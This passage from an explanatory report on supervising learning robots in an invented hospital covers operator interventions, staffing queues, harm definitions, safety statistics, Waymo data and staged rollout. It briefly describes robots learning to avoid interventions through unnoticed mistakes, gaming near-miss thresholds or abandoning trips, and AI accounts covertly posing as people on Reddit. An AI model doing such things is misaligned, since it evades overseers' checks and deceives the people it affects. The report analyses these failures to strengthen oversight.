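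The tasks included inserting memory cards into a computer, assembling a shelf and fitting a car dashboard. The robot succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials on nearly all of them after one to two and a half hours of practice, though the timing belt task took six hours. Policies trained only to imitate people, mostly with the same amount of correction, averaged a 49.7% success rate. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot learning by trial and error succeeded in 48% of trials with the memory card and none with the dashboard.

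The share of time a person spent controlling the arm fell to zero as the success rate rose to 100%. Luo and colleagues observe that the operator made long interventions early on and short ones later. Developers hope to see this pattern, and because the researchers measured success separately, the drop can't be explained by an operator who had stopped paying attention. But nobody was standing in the arm's way, and 100 successes in 100 trials are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, which would mean 60 bad encounters a day in the hospital.

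Luo and colleagues also warn operators against repeatedly finishing the task for the robot, because this inflates its value estimates. In the hospital, a supervisor might always take over when a robot nears someone on crutches and steer it safely past. The robot would then learn that approaching people on crutches turns out well, although it would have hit them if left to its own policy.

The company Physical Intelligence uses corrections in versioned learning. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that turns camera pictures and written instructions into movements. The robot attempts a task many times, and an expert takes over in some attempts. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and the researchers use it to label each of the robot's actions as better or worse than a threshold. They then train the model on all the data, including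 the labels, and instruct it to produce "better" actions when the robot is in use.

On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, the training more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Amin and colleagues evaluated the model by its speed and success rather than by how often experts intervened, so the results show that it improved but not how much less supervision it needed.

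The method labels every human correction as good, whatever the second network predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always correct well, but they acknowledge that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts are inconsistent. They rely on corrections to fix large mistakes and on the robot's own practice to refine the details. The assumption would be riskier in a corridor, where a startled supervisor might jerk a robot backwards into somebody behind it. The robot would then be trained to copy that movement.

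*UniIntervene++* (2026) mentions an alternative called RLIF, which treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward. The robot learns that it got into a bad situation, even if the supervisor responds poorly. But this rewards the robot for avoiding interventions, which it can do either by behaving well or by making mistakes that supervisors don't notice.

### Remote supervisors in people's homes

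Companies have begun selling this arrangement to households. Tau Robotics, a home-cleaning company, assigns a remote operator to each visit. Its chief executive, Alexander Koch, told CBS News in August 2026 that the operators wear virtual-reality goggles, direct the robot around the home and keep people from getting too close to it. With the operator's help, the robot can make beds, load the dishwasher and clean the toilet, according to Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, which draws on a Reuters report.

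Remote supervision also depends on the equipment that connects the supervisor to the robot. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarises a cleaning booked by a reporter from MIT Technology Review. The robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. The company said that heat had shut down the remote operator's equipment. A second visit went better, although the robot knocked things over and left taps dripping. A robot that stalled in a hospital corridor, rather than a home, could hold up an emergency bed.

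1X, a rival company, sells or rents a humanoid called NEO that can do only the most basic chores alone. For anything harder, the owner books a session in an app and an employee operates the robot from California, as BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* explains. The robot's ears light up blue while somebody is connected, and the owner can end the session at any time. These are sensible privacy protections, but they also mean that the employee cannot step in if the robot makes a mistake between sessions.

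The operator has to see the home to supervise the robot. Tau's robots carry cameras on the head and both wrists. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* reports that the operator watches the video live, that supervisors and support staff can view it after a complaint or a safety problem, and that the company's engineers and contractors also have access. Customers cannot refuse the recording, and Tau trains its models on the footage with faces unblurred. The robots' microphones are switched off. 1X lets owners opt out of some data collection, but its employees can hear as well as see during a session.

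A hospital could hardly accept Tau's terms, because its robots pass patients in gowns and families in distress who never booked anything. Blurring faces would help, but it would also hide the frown or flinch that alerts the supervisor to a problem. A compromise might be to show the supervisor clear live video and store only a blurred version, though the robots would learn less from the recordings.

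Both companies present the human operator as temporary. Koch told CBS News that Tau expects to phase out its technicians around 2028 or 2029 and wants to do 1,000 cleanings a week by 2027. With one operator per robot and an hour per visit, that would take 1,000 operator hours a week, or 25 full-time operators, so the company has a strong financial reason to withdraw them. By November 2026, it had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings. One founder said that the robot could already vacuum and mop without help, whereas Koch had said in August that people still mostly directed where it vacuumed. Both statements may have been true when they were made, but neither includes an error rate. The conditions for removing supervisors belong with the staged rollout of such systems.

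### When supervisors stop watching

A person can watch a system closely for an hour if it keeps making mistakes, but their attention wanders when mistakes are rare. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but that the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, who was there to take over in such cases, had been looking at her phone.

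The NTSB gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid it or reduce its force. It also criticised Uber, which had removed the second operator from its test cars. The company relied on the remaining operator as a safeguard but rarely checked whether that person was paying attention, although it had the means to do so.

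Supervisors can also look at everything and still defer to the machine. In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's 2022 experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters judged job applications with help from an AI. Those with the better AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than those with a weaker one. Senft's teacher, by contrast, trusted the robot too little. But even she began typing notes on a laptop at the start of some sessions while keeping an eye on the tablet. The researchers took this as a sign that her workload had eased. They were probably right, but she was also giving the robot less than her full attention.

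Supervisors in the invented hospital would find it hard to stay alert. If one encounter in 1,000 is dangerous, the 20 robots have two dangerous encounters a day between them. A supervisor who watched a single robot for an eight-hour shift would see about 33 encounters, and would have to step in roughly once every 30 shifts, or six weeks of work. Few people could stay ready to press a stop button for that long and then react within a second and a half.

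Short shifts and a second observer would help. The hospital could also test its supervisors by inserting recorded near misses into the video and counting how many they catch, much as airports add images of fake weapons to X-ray screens. If supervisors catch 60% of the inserted events, the hospital should assume that they miss at least 40% of real dangers, since these may be harder to recognise.

### How many supervisors twenty robots need

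At Tau's ratio of one operator per robot, the hospital would need 20 operators at a time, or 60 eight-hour shifts a day. Hospitals would not pay for that much labor to move linen. The usual alternative is for one person to supervise many robots and respond when one requests help.

The supervisor's workload is the number of calls per hour multiplied by the minutes each call takes. Suppose the 20 robots make six calls an hour, which is about 7% of their encounters, and each call takes three minutes. The supervisor is then busy for 18 minutes an hour, or 30% of the time. Even at this moderate workload, 30% of calls arrive while the supervisor is dealing with another robot.

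The same figures give the chance that two or more robots need help at the same time. Each robot needs help 0.30 ÷ 20 = 1.5% of the time. If the robots get into difficulty independently and somebody answers every call immediately, the chance that none needs help at a given moment is 0.985²⁰ = 73.9%, and the chance that exactly one does is 20 × 0.015 × 0.985¹⁹ = 22.5%. That leaves 3.6% for two or more, or about 51 minutes a day. The table gives the results for other call rates. The waiting times come from a standard queueing formula for one supervisor and calls that arrive at random.

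| Calls per hour | Supervisor busy | Calls that have to wait | Average wait for those calls | Time when two or more robots need help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 1.7 minutes | 0.4% |
| 6 | 30% | 30% | 2.1 minutes | 3.6% |
| 12 | 60% | 60% | 3.8 minutes | 12% |
| 20 | 100% | Nearly all | Keeps growing | 26% |

The real figures would be worse than those in the last column, because a robot that has to wait for a single supervisor needs help for longer. Robots also don't get into difficulty independently, since a broken lift or a fire alarm would stop several at once, when staff are busiest too. Robots make the most mistakes when they start learning, so a hospital that plans its staffing around how often it expects them to need help after three months would have too few supervisors in the first month.

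A two-minute wait is acceptable if the robot has stopped against a wall and nobody needs to get past, but far too long if it has pinned a patient's drip line. One supervisor can therefore oversee 20 robots only if the robots can wait safely in almost every difficulty they meet.

### Whether better alerts would be enough

These staffing calculations assume that a robot can detect when it needs help. Developers often answer worries about vigilance by proposing better alerts, so that the supervisor can do something else until a program detects an unfamiliar or risky situation. This works well for a robot that can't find its way around a parked bed, because it has already stopped, it can detect that it isn't moving, and a person can solve the problem in a minute.

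Alerts are less reliable for rare dangers. Suppose a detector recognises 95% of the hospital's dangerous encounters and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It catches an average of 1.9 of the two dangerous encounters each day but also raises about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 54 is real. A supervisor who has dismissed 53 in a row is likely to dismiss the next one, just as Senft's teacher came to skip good suggestions automatically. The developer can raise the threshold so that the detector flags only 0.5% of safe encounters, or ten a day, but it will then miss more of the dangerous ones, leaving them unsupervised.

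Saunders and colleagues recognised this when they suggested letting the human take breaks. They point out that a program that decides when to call the human must catch every new kind of catastrophe, unless it can block the action itself. Meeting this requirement is nearly as hard as building a perfect Blocker. A detector that learns from past interventions is weakest against dangers no supervisor has met before.

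An alert also has to come early enough for the supervisor to respond. A supervisor who is reading email needs several seconds to look up, work out which robot sent it and understand what that robot is doing. A robot moving at 1.0 m/s covers 5 m in five seconds. It would have to stop by itself as soon as it sent the alert, and the speed cap and the safety filter would have to protect people in the meantime.

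*UniIntervene++* goes further and uses a second learning program to intervene. This program decides when to step in, what to do instead and when to return control. People can still take over as a last resort. If the program works, they will have to do so less often, which saves labour, but the cases they do handle will be more unusual and they will have less practice at handling them.

With better alerts, the hospital could and should employ fewer people to free stuck robots, but it still shouldn't let the robots try anything that would be dangerous if the supervisor were looking away. The robots' speed and range of permitted actions should be safe even when the supervisor is least attentive. The hospital can find out how attentive that is by planting test events late on a night shift.

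## Measuring harm while the system is still changing

Planted test events show how many dangers a supervisor misses. To find out how many people the robots hurt, the hospital has to define harm and count it, even though the robots' learned policy may be different next week.

### Worse than what?

Before the invented hospital had robots, porters pushed the trolleys, and they bumped into people too. Whether the robots do harm therefore depends on the comparison. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, put the most widely accepted philosophical account into a formula. An action harms somebody if that person would have been better off under a default action:

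harm = max(0, wellbeing under the default action − actual wellbeing)

They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are identical, but half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it. Treatment 2 therefore harms 10% of all patients, while treatment 1 harms nobody.

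The same can happen in a corridor. If porters used to injure five people a year and the robots injure five, the total is unchanged, but the people injured are almost certainly different. A porter would hardly ever have hurt the same visitor at the same moment, so nearly everyone a robot injures would otherwise have been unhurt. The hospital needs to count these people as well as total injuries, because a fall in the total is a good reason to keep the robots but no comfort to the people they injure.

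*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and worse than the outcome of some alternative. The two definitions give different results when a doctor prescribes the right drug and the patient has a rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient. But if the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, the formula above gives zero harm, because the doctor followed them.

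Richens and colleagues reply that nobody has to choose that default. Someone who asks whether the drug hurt the patient is comparing it with no treatment, and by that comparison it did. They also object that the rival definition leads us to blame too many people. In their example, an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, another sniper would have shot him instead. The rival definition counts the officer's decision as harmful even though he could not have saved the soldier.

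The reply about the drug seems right, but it gives a lot of power to whoever picks the default. If the default is "follow the approved policy", a robot that follows its approved policy and knocks a patient over counts as having done no harm. The hospital should write down its default before it sees any results. For the decision to use robots at all, the natural default is to have porters do the work.

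Comparing each weekly update only with the previous version hides any harm that both versions do and lets slow decline go unnoticed. If each update raises the injury rate by 2%, a change too small to detect in a week, the rate after a year is 1.02⁵² ≈ 2.8 times what it was. Comparing each version with a fixed baseline would reveal the increase.

### Harm on the way to a safe policy

A system can end up with a safe policy after hurting many people on the way. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that the usual guarantees for one common family of algorithms let good rounds cancel bad ones. Take the hospital's budget of 40 close passes a day. Robots that made 80 one day and none the next would have a total excess of zero, despite breaking the limit every second day. The researchers therefore add up only the violations:

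cumulative violation = sum over all rounds of max(0, cost − budget)

By this measure, the robots accumulate an excess of 40 every two days. Careful driving tomorrow does not undo a crash today.

Müller and colleagues prove that an algorithm with penalty multipliers, like the one described earlier, can make this total grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so the average violation shrinks towards zero. Their bound grows in proportion to T^0.93, which is about 380,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constant factors. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) improves this to the square root of T, which is 1,000 for the same number of rounds. Both proofs cover only problems with a limited number of situations and actions, and both permit violations early in learning.

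Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, apply a similar measure to simulated robots. They divide the average excess by the budget, so a score of 0 means the robot never exceeded the budget. In the earlier hospital example, the robots made 240, 140, 60 and 20 close passes over four days, against a daily budget of 40. The excesses are 200, 100, 20 and 0, an average of 80 a day, which gives a score of 2. The fourth day alone would score 0.

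Something similar happened in one of their simulated tasks, where a humanoid had to move fast without exceeding a speed limit. All four methods they compared met the safety budget at the end of training, but three had exceeded it earlier, one by an average of more than the budget itself. The fourth stayed within the budget but barely learned the task. The method that exceeded the budget most also learned most efficiently on average across the eight tasks, so a developer short of time might well choose it.

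Totals can also hide how a violation feels to the person affected. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) proposes measuring the longest run of unsafe steps. A robot that follows one patient too closely for ten seconds probably frightens that patient more than a one-second close pass would frighten each of ten people. The paper also warns that an agent may lower its total by ending its attempts early. A hospital robot that abandoned half its trips would make fewer close passes, so the hospital should count them per delivery as well as per day.

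### How little a clean record proves

Close passes are common enough to count in a day, but injuries should be rare. If each encounter has a probability p of injuring somebody, the chance of n encounters without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is 3. After n encounters without an injury, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate is therefore about

3 ÷ n

A higher rate than this would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record.

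The hospital robots need 300,000 encounters without an injury, or 150 days, to show that they injure fewer than 1 person in 100,000 encounters. A single injury raises the requirement to about 474,000 encounters, or 237 days. Even robots three times safer than required, with a true rate of 1 injury in 300,000 encounters, have only a 37% chance of getting through 300,000 encounters without an injury.

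With weekly updates, each version has only 14,000 encounters. After a week without injuries, the upper bound on the injury rate is 3 ÷ 14,000, or about 1 in 4,700, so the hospital could not rule out a robot that injures somebody every two or three days. Online learning makes this worse because the policy keeps changing during the 150 days. A clean record then bounds only the average risk over that period, and the policy in use on the last day may be more dangerous than the average.

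Starting from zero every week is wasteful if the new version behaves almost exactly like the old one. The developer can run both versions on recorded encounters and count how often they choose different actions. If they differ in 2% of encounters, the old version's record still counts for the other 98%, and the developer can stage the rest by having staff walk towards the robot in those situations. After 6,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the risk in those situations is 1 in 2,000. Since they make up 2% of encounters, they add at most 1 in 100,000 to the overall risk. Waiting for 6,000 of them to occur naturally would take the full 150 days.

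This works only if the robots' surroundings haven't changed. A record from the outpatient wing is poor evidence for the children's ward. The staged trials also depend on realistic acting, and a healthy porter on borrowed crutches keeps his balance better than a patient would. Only the speed cap needs no new test after an update. The developer can't skip the replay even when the update was small, because a small change to a neural network can alter its behaviour in unexpected places.

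### What Waymo's figures can establish

Self-driving cars have the same statistical problem on a larger scale. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same 3 ÷ n rule, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

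Waymo, the robotaxi company, has now driven nearly that far. In September 2026 it reported that its cars had covered over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its detailed tables, which run to March and count deaths and serious injuries together, imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 50.

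The baseline is the human rate of police-reported crashes in the same areas and on the same types of road, weighted toward the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo raises this rate for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police, whereas its own cars record nearly everything. Without this correction, the cars would still show a reduction in injury crashes of about 73%, instead of 82%. The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. The cars had 13 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 340 expected from the baseline, and 73 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 139 expected.

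The company concedes that no perfect comparison exists. The baseline does not adjust for the time of day, though crashes are more common late at night. It also covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. It is therefore suitable for judging whether the cars are safer than current traffic, but not whether they are as safe as a sober, attentive driver. Analysts also object that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

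Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in three cities. The company lists this as a 100% reduction, but the 3 ÷ n rule gives a more modest result.

| City | Miles driven | 95% upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 15.8 million | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 0.56 | 0.23 |

The Los Angeles record is good evidence by itself. In Atlanta, the true rate could be twice the human rate, and the reason to doubt this is the cars' record in other cities. Relying on that record is reasonable if the roads are similar, but it means applying evidence from one place to another, as the hospital would between its wards.

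The hospital also has to correct for unreported accidents. Its robots log every touch, but porters often don't report minor bumps. If the porters' records contain 4 bumps a month and the robots' logs contain 12, the robots look three times worse. But if porters report only a quarter of their bumps, they actually cause 16 a month, more than the robots. The hospital should therefore have observers count the porters' bumps before the robots arrive, because it cannot do so afterwards.

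### Near misses as a substitute

A near miss is an event that almost caused harm. If 1% of the hospital's encounters are near misses, each weekly version has about 140 of them. A new version with only 70 is almost certainly better by this measure, whereas a difference in injuries could take months to detect.

A common way to define a near miss is by time to collision, the gap between two parties divided by their closing speed. A robot moving at 1.0 m/s and a visitor walking towards it at 1.6 m/s are 1.5 seconds from a collision when they are 3.9 m apart. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, many ordinary head-on encounters in a corridor would count as near misses, because people often step aside later than that. A robot that drives alongside a patient at the same speed, 10 cm away, has an infinite time to collision because the gap isn't closing, so the hospital would need a limit on distance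 too.

Another substitute is the intervention rate, or how often supervisors step in. It falls when the robots improve, but also when supervisors stop paying attention. The planted events described earlier can help tell the two causes apart.

Any such measure is useful only if it predicts injuries. In 2010, Guo and colleagues compared near crashes with crashes among human drivers, using data from about 100 cars fitted with cameras and sensors. There were roughly eleven near crashes for each crash, and the two frequencies were strongly related. This is encouraging, but most of the crashes were minor, and nobody seems to have established a similar relationship for delivery robots.

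Evaluating a learning system also requires stronger evidence than a correlation between near misses and injuries, because an update can change how dangerous each near miss is. Suppose a new version halves the number of near misses by waiting more often, but drives faster when it moves. If each remaining near miss is three times as likely to injure somebody, injuries rise by 50%. If the developer includes near misses in the reward, the robots may also learn to stay just above the threshold, so the hospital should keep at least one measure of danger out of the training.

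### Checking every day

A developer with a daily count of near misses will check it daily. This helps catch trouble, but it makes ordinary statistical tests less reliable. When two versions are equally safe, a standard test wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time if the developer looks once, at a time fixed in advance. With ten evenly spaced looks at the growing data, the chance of at least one false result is about 19%. A developer who stops at the first favourable result will sometimes release a version no better than the old one.

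A sequential test allows for repeated looks at the data. Suppose the hospital wants evidence that fewer than 1% of encounters are near misses, and hopes the true rate is 0.5%. It starts with a score of 1. After each encounter, it multiplies the score by the probability of the result at a 0.5% rate divided by its probability at a 1% rate. A near miss halves the score (0.005 ÷ 0.01), and an encounter without one multiplies it by 1.00505 (0.995 ÷ 0.99). The version passes if the score reaches 20.

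If the true rate is 1% or higher, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often anybody checks. A version with no near misses passes after 595 encounters, and each near miss adds about 138. At a true rate of 0.5%, passing takes about 1,900 encounters on average, or just under a day. But the policy has to stay fixed during the test. If it is still learning, a score of 20 is evidence only that the rate was below 1% at some point, and it may have risen since.

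### Testing a new policy on old data

Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform, before anyone is exposed to it. The simplest method gives more weight to past encounters in which the robot acted as it probably would under the new policy.

Suppose that under the old policy, the robot passed 80% of the time and waited 20% when somebody approached. Under the new policy, it passes 40% of the time and waits 60%. Each old encounter in which the robot passed gets a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, and each one in which it waited gets 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3.

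| Action | Old encounters | People startled | Weight | Weighted number startled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 8,000 | 160 | 0.5 | 80 |
| Wait | 2,000 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Total | 10,000 | 170 | | 110 |

The new policy would startle an estimated 1.1% of people instead of 1.7%. But 30 of the 110 estimated startles come from only ten encounters, so the estimate is less certain than the number of encounters suggests. The problem grows when a robot makes many choices in a row, because the weights multiply. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely to make each of 20 choices, that encounter gets a weight of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. If the old policy never waited, the data contain no information about waiting. The robots' behaviour therefore has to vary somewhat, which is an argument for a little exploration among actions already known to be harmless.

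In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Philip Thomas and colleagues built such estimates into the learning algorithm. The developer specifies the behaviour to avoid and the highest acceptable probability that it will occur. The algorithm uses part of the old data to choose a new policy and the rest to test it. If the test doesn't show with enough confidence that the policy is acceptable, the algorithm returns no solution. They tried this on insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients. The approach suits a hospital well as long as its old policy was tolerable, since the hospital can keep using that policy when the algorithm finds no acceptable replacement.

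The method assumes that people react as they did when the robots collected the data. In 2020, Yash Chandak and colleagues extended it to conditions that change smoothly, by forecasting a policy's future performance from the trend in its past performance. Their extension could account for staff gradually losing their fear of the robots, but not for a ward that moves overnight.

### People who stop responding

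Much of the harm a social robot does is undetectable by sensors. Complaints reveal some of it, but patients who are confused or don't speak the local language may never complain. Surveys reveal more, but only from people who are still there to answer them.

People who stop responding to a robot can put themselves in danger. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance published by the University of York, Menon uses the term "social credibility" for a robot's adherence to the norms of its surroundings. A care robot that notices an oven has been left on may need a person to switch the oven off. If the robot has already interrupted that person ten times about snacks, they may ignore the warning or switch off the robot instead.

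An experiment at the University of Hertfordshire tested this with 30 people, who sat in a furnished house solving sudoku puzzles. A robot interrupted each person four times, with one warning about the oven, two about kitchen power sockets and one about another robot overheating. With half of the participants, the robot was polite, kept a suitable distance and faced them when it spoke. With the others, it spoke abruptly, came too close, approached from behind and looked at the floor.

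| Warning | Responded to the polite robot | Responded to the rude robot |
|---|---|---|
| Oven left on | 79% | 50% |
| Some sockets still on | 71% | 31% |
| Other robot overheating | 79% | 56% |

Menon's summary gives no figures for the first warning about the sockets. Some of those who did respond to the rude robot went to look at the hazard but left it as it was. They also rated the hazards as less dangerous than the other group did.

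The study was preliminary, and its percentages fit groups of 14 and 16 rather than the stated 15. If so, 10 of 14 people responded to the polite robot's second socket warning, and 5 of 16 responded to the rude robot's. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and it was the largest one reported. It's also unclear which of the rude robot's several norm violations mattered. Still, all three differences point the same way, and the idea is plausible. A hospital could test it simply by recording what share of people move when a robot asks them to stand clear, and whether that share falls over the months.

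Menon proposes that the robot drop its less important interruptions once its credibility falls below a threshold, so that people still listen to the urgent ones. This requires an estimate of credibility, which the Instagram experiment shows can be hard to get. Krishna and colleagues' agent learned from single interactions with many people, so it could not detect somebody who would have answered once and then lost patience.

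### An average that improves as people leave

The average outcome can improve when the people harmed most start avoiding the system. Suppose 40 of the hospital's 2,000 daily encounters are with people on crutches. An update makes the robots pass people more smoothly, which suits most visitors but not those who need extra room. After a few weeks, most patients on crutches avoid the corridor.

| | Before the update | After the update | After most people on crutches leave |
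|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with people on crutches | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Near misses with them | 0.8 (2%) | 4 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
| Encounters with everyone else | 1,960 | 1,960 | 1,960 |
| Near misses with everyone else | 19.2 | 12 | 12 |
| Overall near-miss rate | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.66% |

The overall rate improves twice, but the first improvement masks a fivefold increase in risk for people on crutches, and the second happens because 30 of them a day have stopped using the corridor. Counting near misses separately for people on crutches would show the increase within a week, with about 28 instead of 6. To notice that people had stopped using the corridor, the hospital would have to count who uses it and compare this with the number of patients on crutches who have appointments at the other end.

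As with the chatbots that singled out susceptible users, separate averages help only if the developer counts the right group.

### Taking part without knowing it

A learning system tries things on people to see what happens, and some people object to this even if they come to no other harm. The formula for harm can include this objection because Richens and colleagues let a person's wellbeing depend on what was done as well as on the result. Somebody who would have refused to take part then counts as worse off for having been included.

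In their Instagram experiment, Krishna and colleagues did not ask people for consent before the agent approached them, although the agent disclosed what it was. The researchers sent a follow-up message whether or not the person had replied, even though it began by thanking them for responding. The message explained that the answers would help improve an AI, and recipients could ask for theirs not to be used.

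Researchers at the University of Zurich were much less open. From late 2024 to early 2025, they used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Some accounts posed as people such as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The researchers tailored some comments to the user being answered, using personal details such as age, gender and political views that a language model had guessed from the user's earlier posts. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators learned of the experiment only after it was over, and told users in April 2025. After an outcry, the researchers said they would not publish the results.

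The researchers had defended the secrecy as necessary because people may respond differently if they know they are arguing with a machine. This is a real difficulty for research on persuasion, but it doesn't justify posing as a rape survivor. Disclosure made no detectable difference on Instagram, so a developer should at least test whether secrecy is needed. People checked the output in both experiments, but that was not enough either, because a reviewer can't consent on behalf of the person who reads a comment.

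The hospital could estimate this kind of harm by explaining the robots' learning to a sample of visitors and asking whether they would have agreed to take part. If 30% said no, about 12 of the 40 people who meet an exploratory action each day would be taking part against their wishes. Signs at the entrance, a light on any robot that is exploring and a route without robots would let some of them avoid taking part. A patient who arrives by ambulance can't read a sign or choose another route, so the robots should not explore near the emergency department.

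## Staged rollout and approval of systems that keep changing

Keeping robots out of the emergency department while they explore protects patients. A staged rollout applies the same kind of limit to the whole deployment. The robots start where they can't hurt anyone, and they must pass a stage gate before the developer lets them meet more people or withdraws some supervision. A stage gate is a condition that the developer sets in advance, such as 3,000 encounters without an injury.

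### Six stages from simulator to hospital

The table shows a typical sequence for the invented hospital.

| Stage | What the developer learns | People exposed | Reason to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Whether the policy copes with ordinary traffic and with rare events such as falls | Nobody | A collision in a scenario that the last version handled |
| Silent running | How often the policy would have acted differently from a porter | Nobody, though the sensors record people | A choice that would have put somebody in danger |
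| Closed site | Whether the sensors, brakes and speed cap work on a physical robot | Staff who volunteered | A failed stop, or contact above the force limit |
| Supervised use | How patients and visitors react to the robot | People in one corridor, with a supervisor beside each robot | An injury, or more interventions than the plan allows |
| Limited area | Whether the robots manage with one supervisor for several machines | Everyone in one wing | An injury, or too many near misses with any group of people |
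| Wider use | Rare harms, and changes in how people behave over months | Everyone in the hospital | The same, or a steady decline in how many people use the corridors |

The developer should send a faulty version back to the earliest stage that could have revealed the fault. If the robots misjudge people on crutches, they could safely get the practice they lack in a simulator, whereas more practice in the corridor would put more patients at risk.

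In silent running, which car companies call shadow mode, the policy outputs movements but nothing carries them out. A porter pushes a trolley fitted with the robot's sensors, so the policy receives the same pictures as it would on a robot. If the policy's choice differs from the porter's in 3% of 10,000 encounters, the developer has 300 cases to review. In some of them the policy will have blundered, and in others it will have chosen better than the porter.

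This method can't show how people would have reacted to the robot. If the porter waited where the policy would have passed on the left, the recording shows only what the patient did when the porter waited. People also behave differently towards a porter than towards a machine. The developer can begin to test social behaviour properly only once the robots act among people, so supervised use has to come before any claim that they behave well.

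An updated version has to go through the stages again, though a small update may need only a replay in simulation, a day of silent running and a week on one robot. Online learning doesn't fit this scheme because the policy changes during each stage, so the version that enters the next stage isn't the one the developer tested. The developer can still test whatever stays fixed, such as the speed cap, the safety filter and the list of permitted actions. If those can't keep people from being hurt whatever policy the robots learn, the robots shouldn't be learning online in that part of the hospital.

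### Why a clean stage does not justify a large jump

After n encounters without an injury, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate is about 3 ÷ n, as the section on measuring harm explained. If the next stage has k times as many encounters, the expected number of injuries could be as high as

(3 ÷ n) × k × n = 3k

Suppose one hospital robot completes 3,000 encounters in 30 days and injures nobody.

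| Next 30 days | Encounters | k | Upper bound on expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot | 3,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Two robots | 6,000 | 2 | 6 |
| Five robots | 15,000 | 5 | 15 |
| All 20 robots | 60,000 | 20 | 60 |

The real number would probably be much lower, but the clean month can't rule out 60 injuries.

To bring the bound down to one expected injury, the developer would have to limit the next stage to a third of the whole record so far. The record would grow by a third at each stage, so making it a hundred times longer would take 16 clean stages. Few companies would accept that pace, so developers also have to rely on other evidence, such as a speed cap that makes serious injury unlikely or trials with padded dummies.

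The harm also depends on how soon the developer finds out. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the 20 robots would injure two people a day. They would hurt one or two people if a nurse reported the first injury at once and the robots stopped within the hour, but about 28 if reports took two weeks to reach the developer. A hospital with slow incident reporting should therefore speed it up before adding robots.

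Some harms take longer to appear than the incidents that get reported. Patients may take several weeks to start avoiding a corridor, so a ten-day stage can't detect this, however many encounters it includes. Each stage needs a minimum duration as well as a minimum number of encounters.

### California's permits for driverless cars

Driverless cars have the longest record of staged rollout among the public. Their fleets mostly use versioned learning, so a car doesn't usually change its policy while it drives.

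Rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026 require three stages. A manufacturer first tests with a safety driver, then tests without one, and then applies to carry the public. Each test stage must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. Robotaxi companies need separate approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements did not change (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

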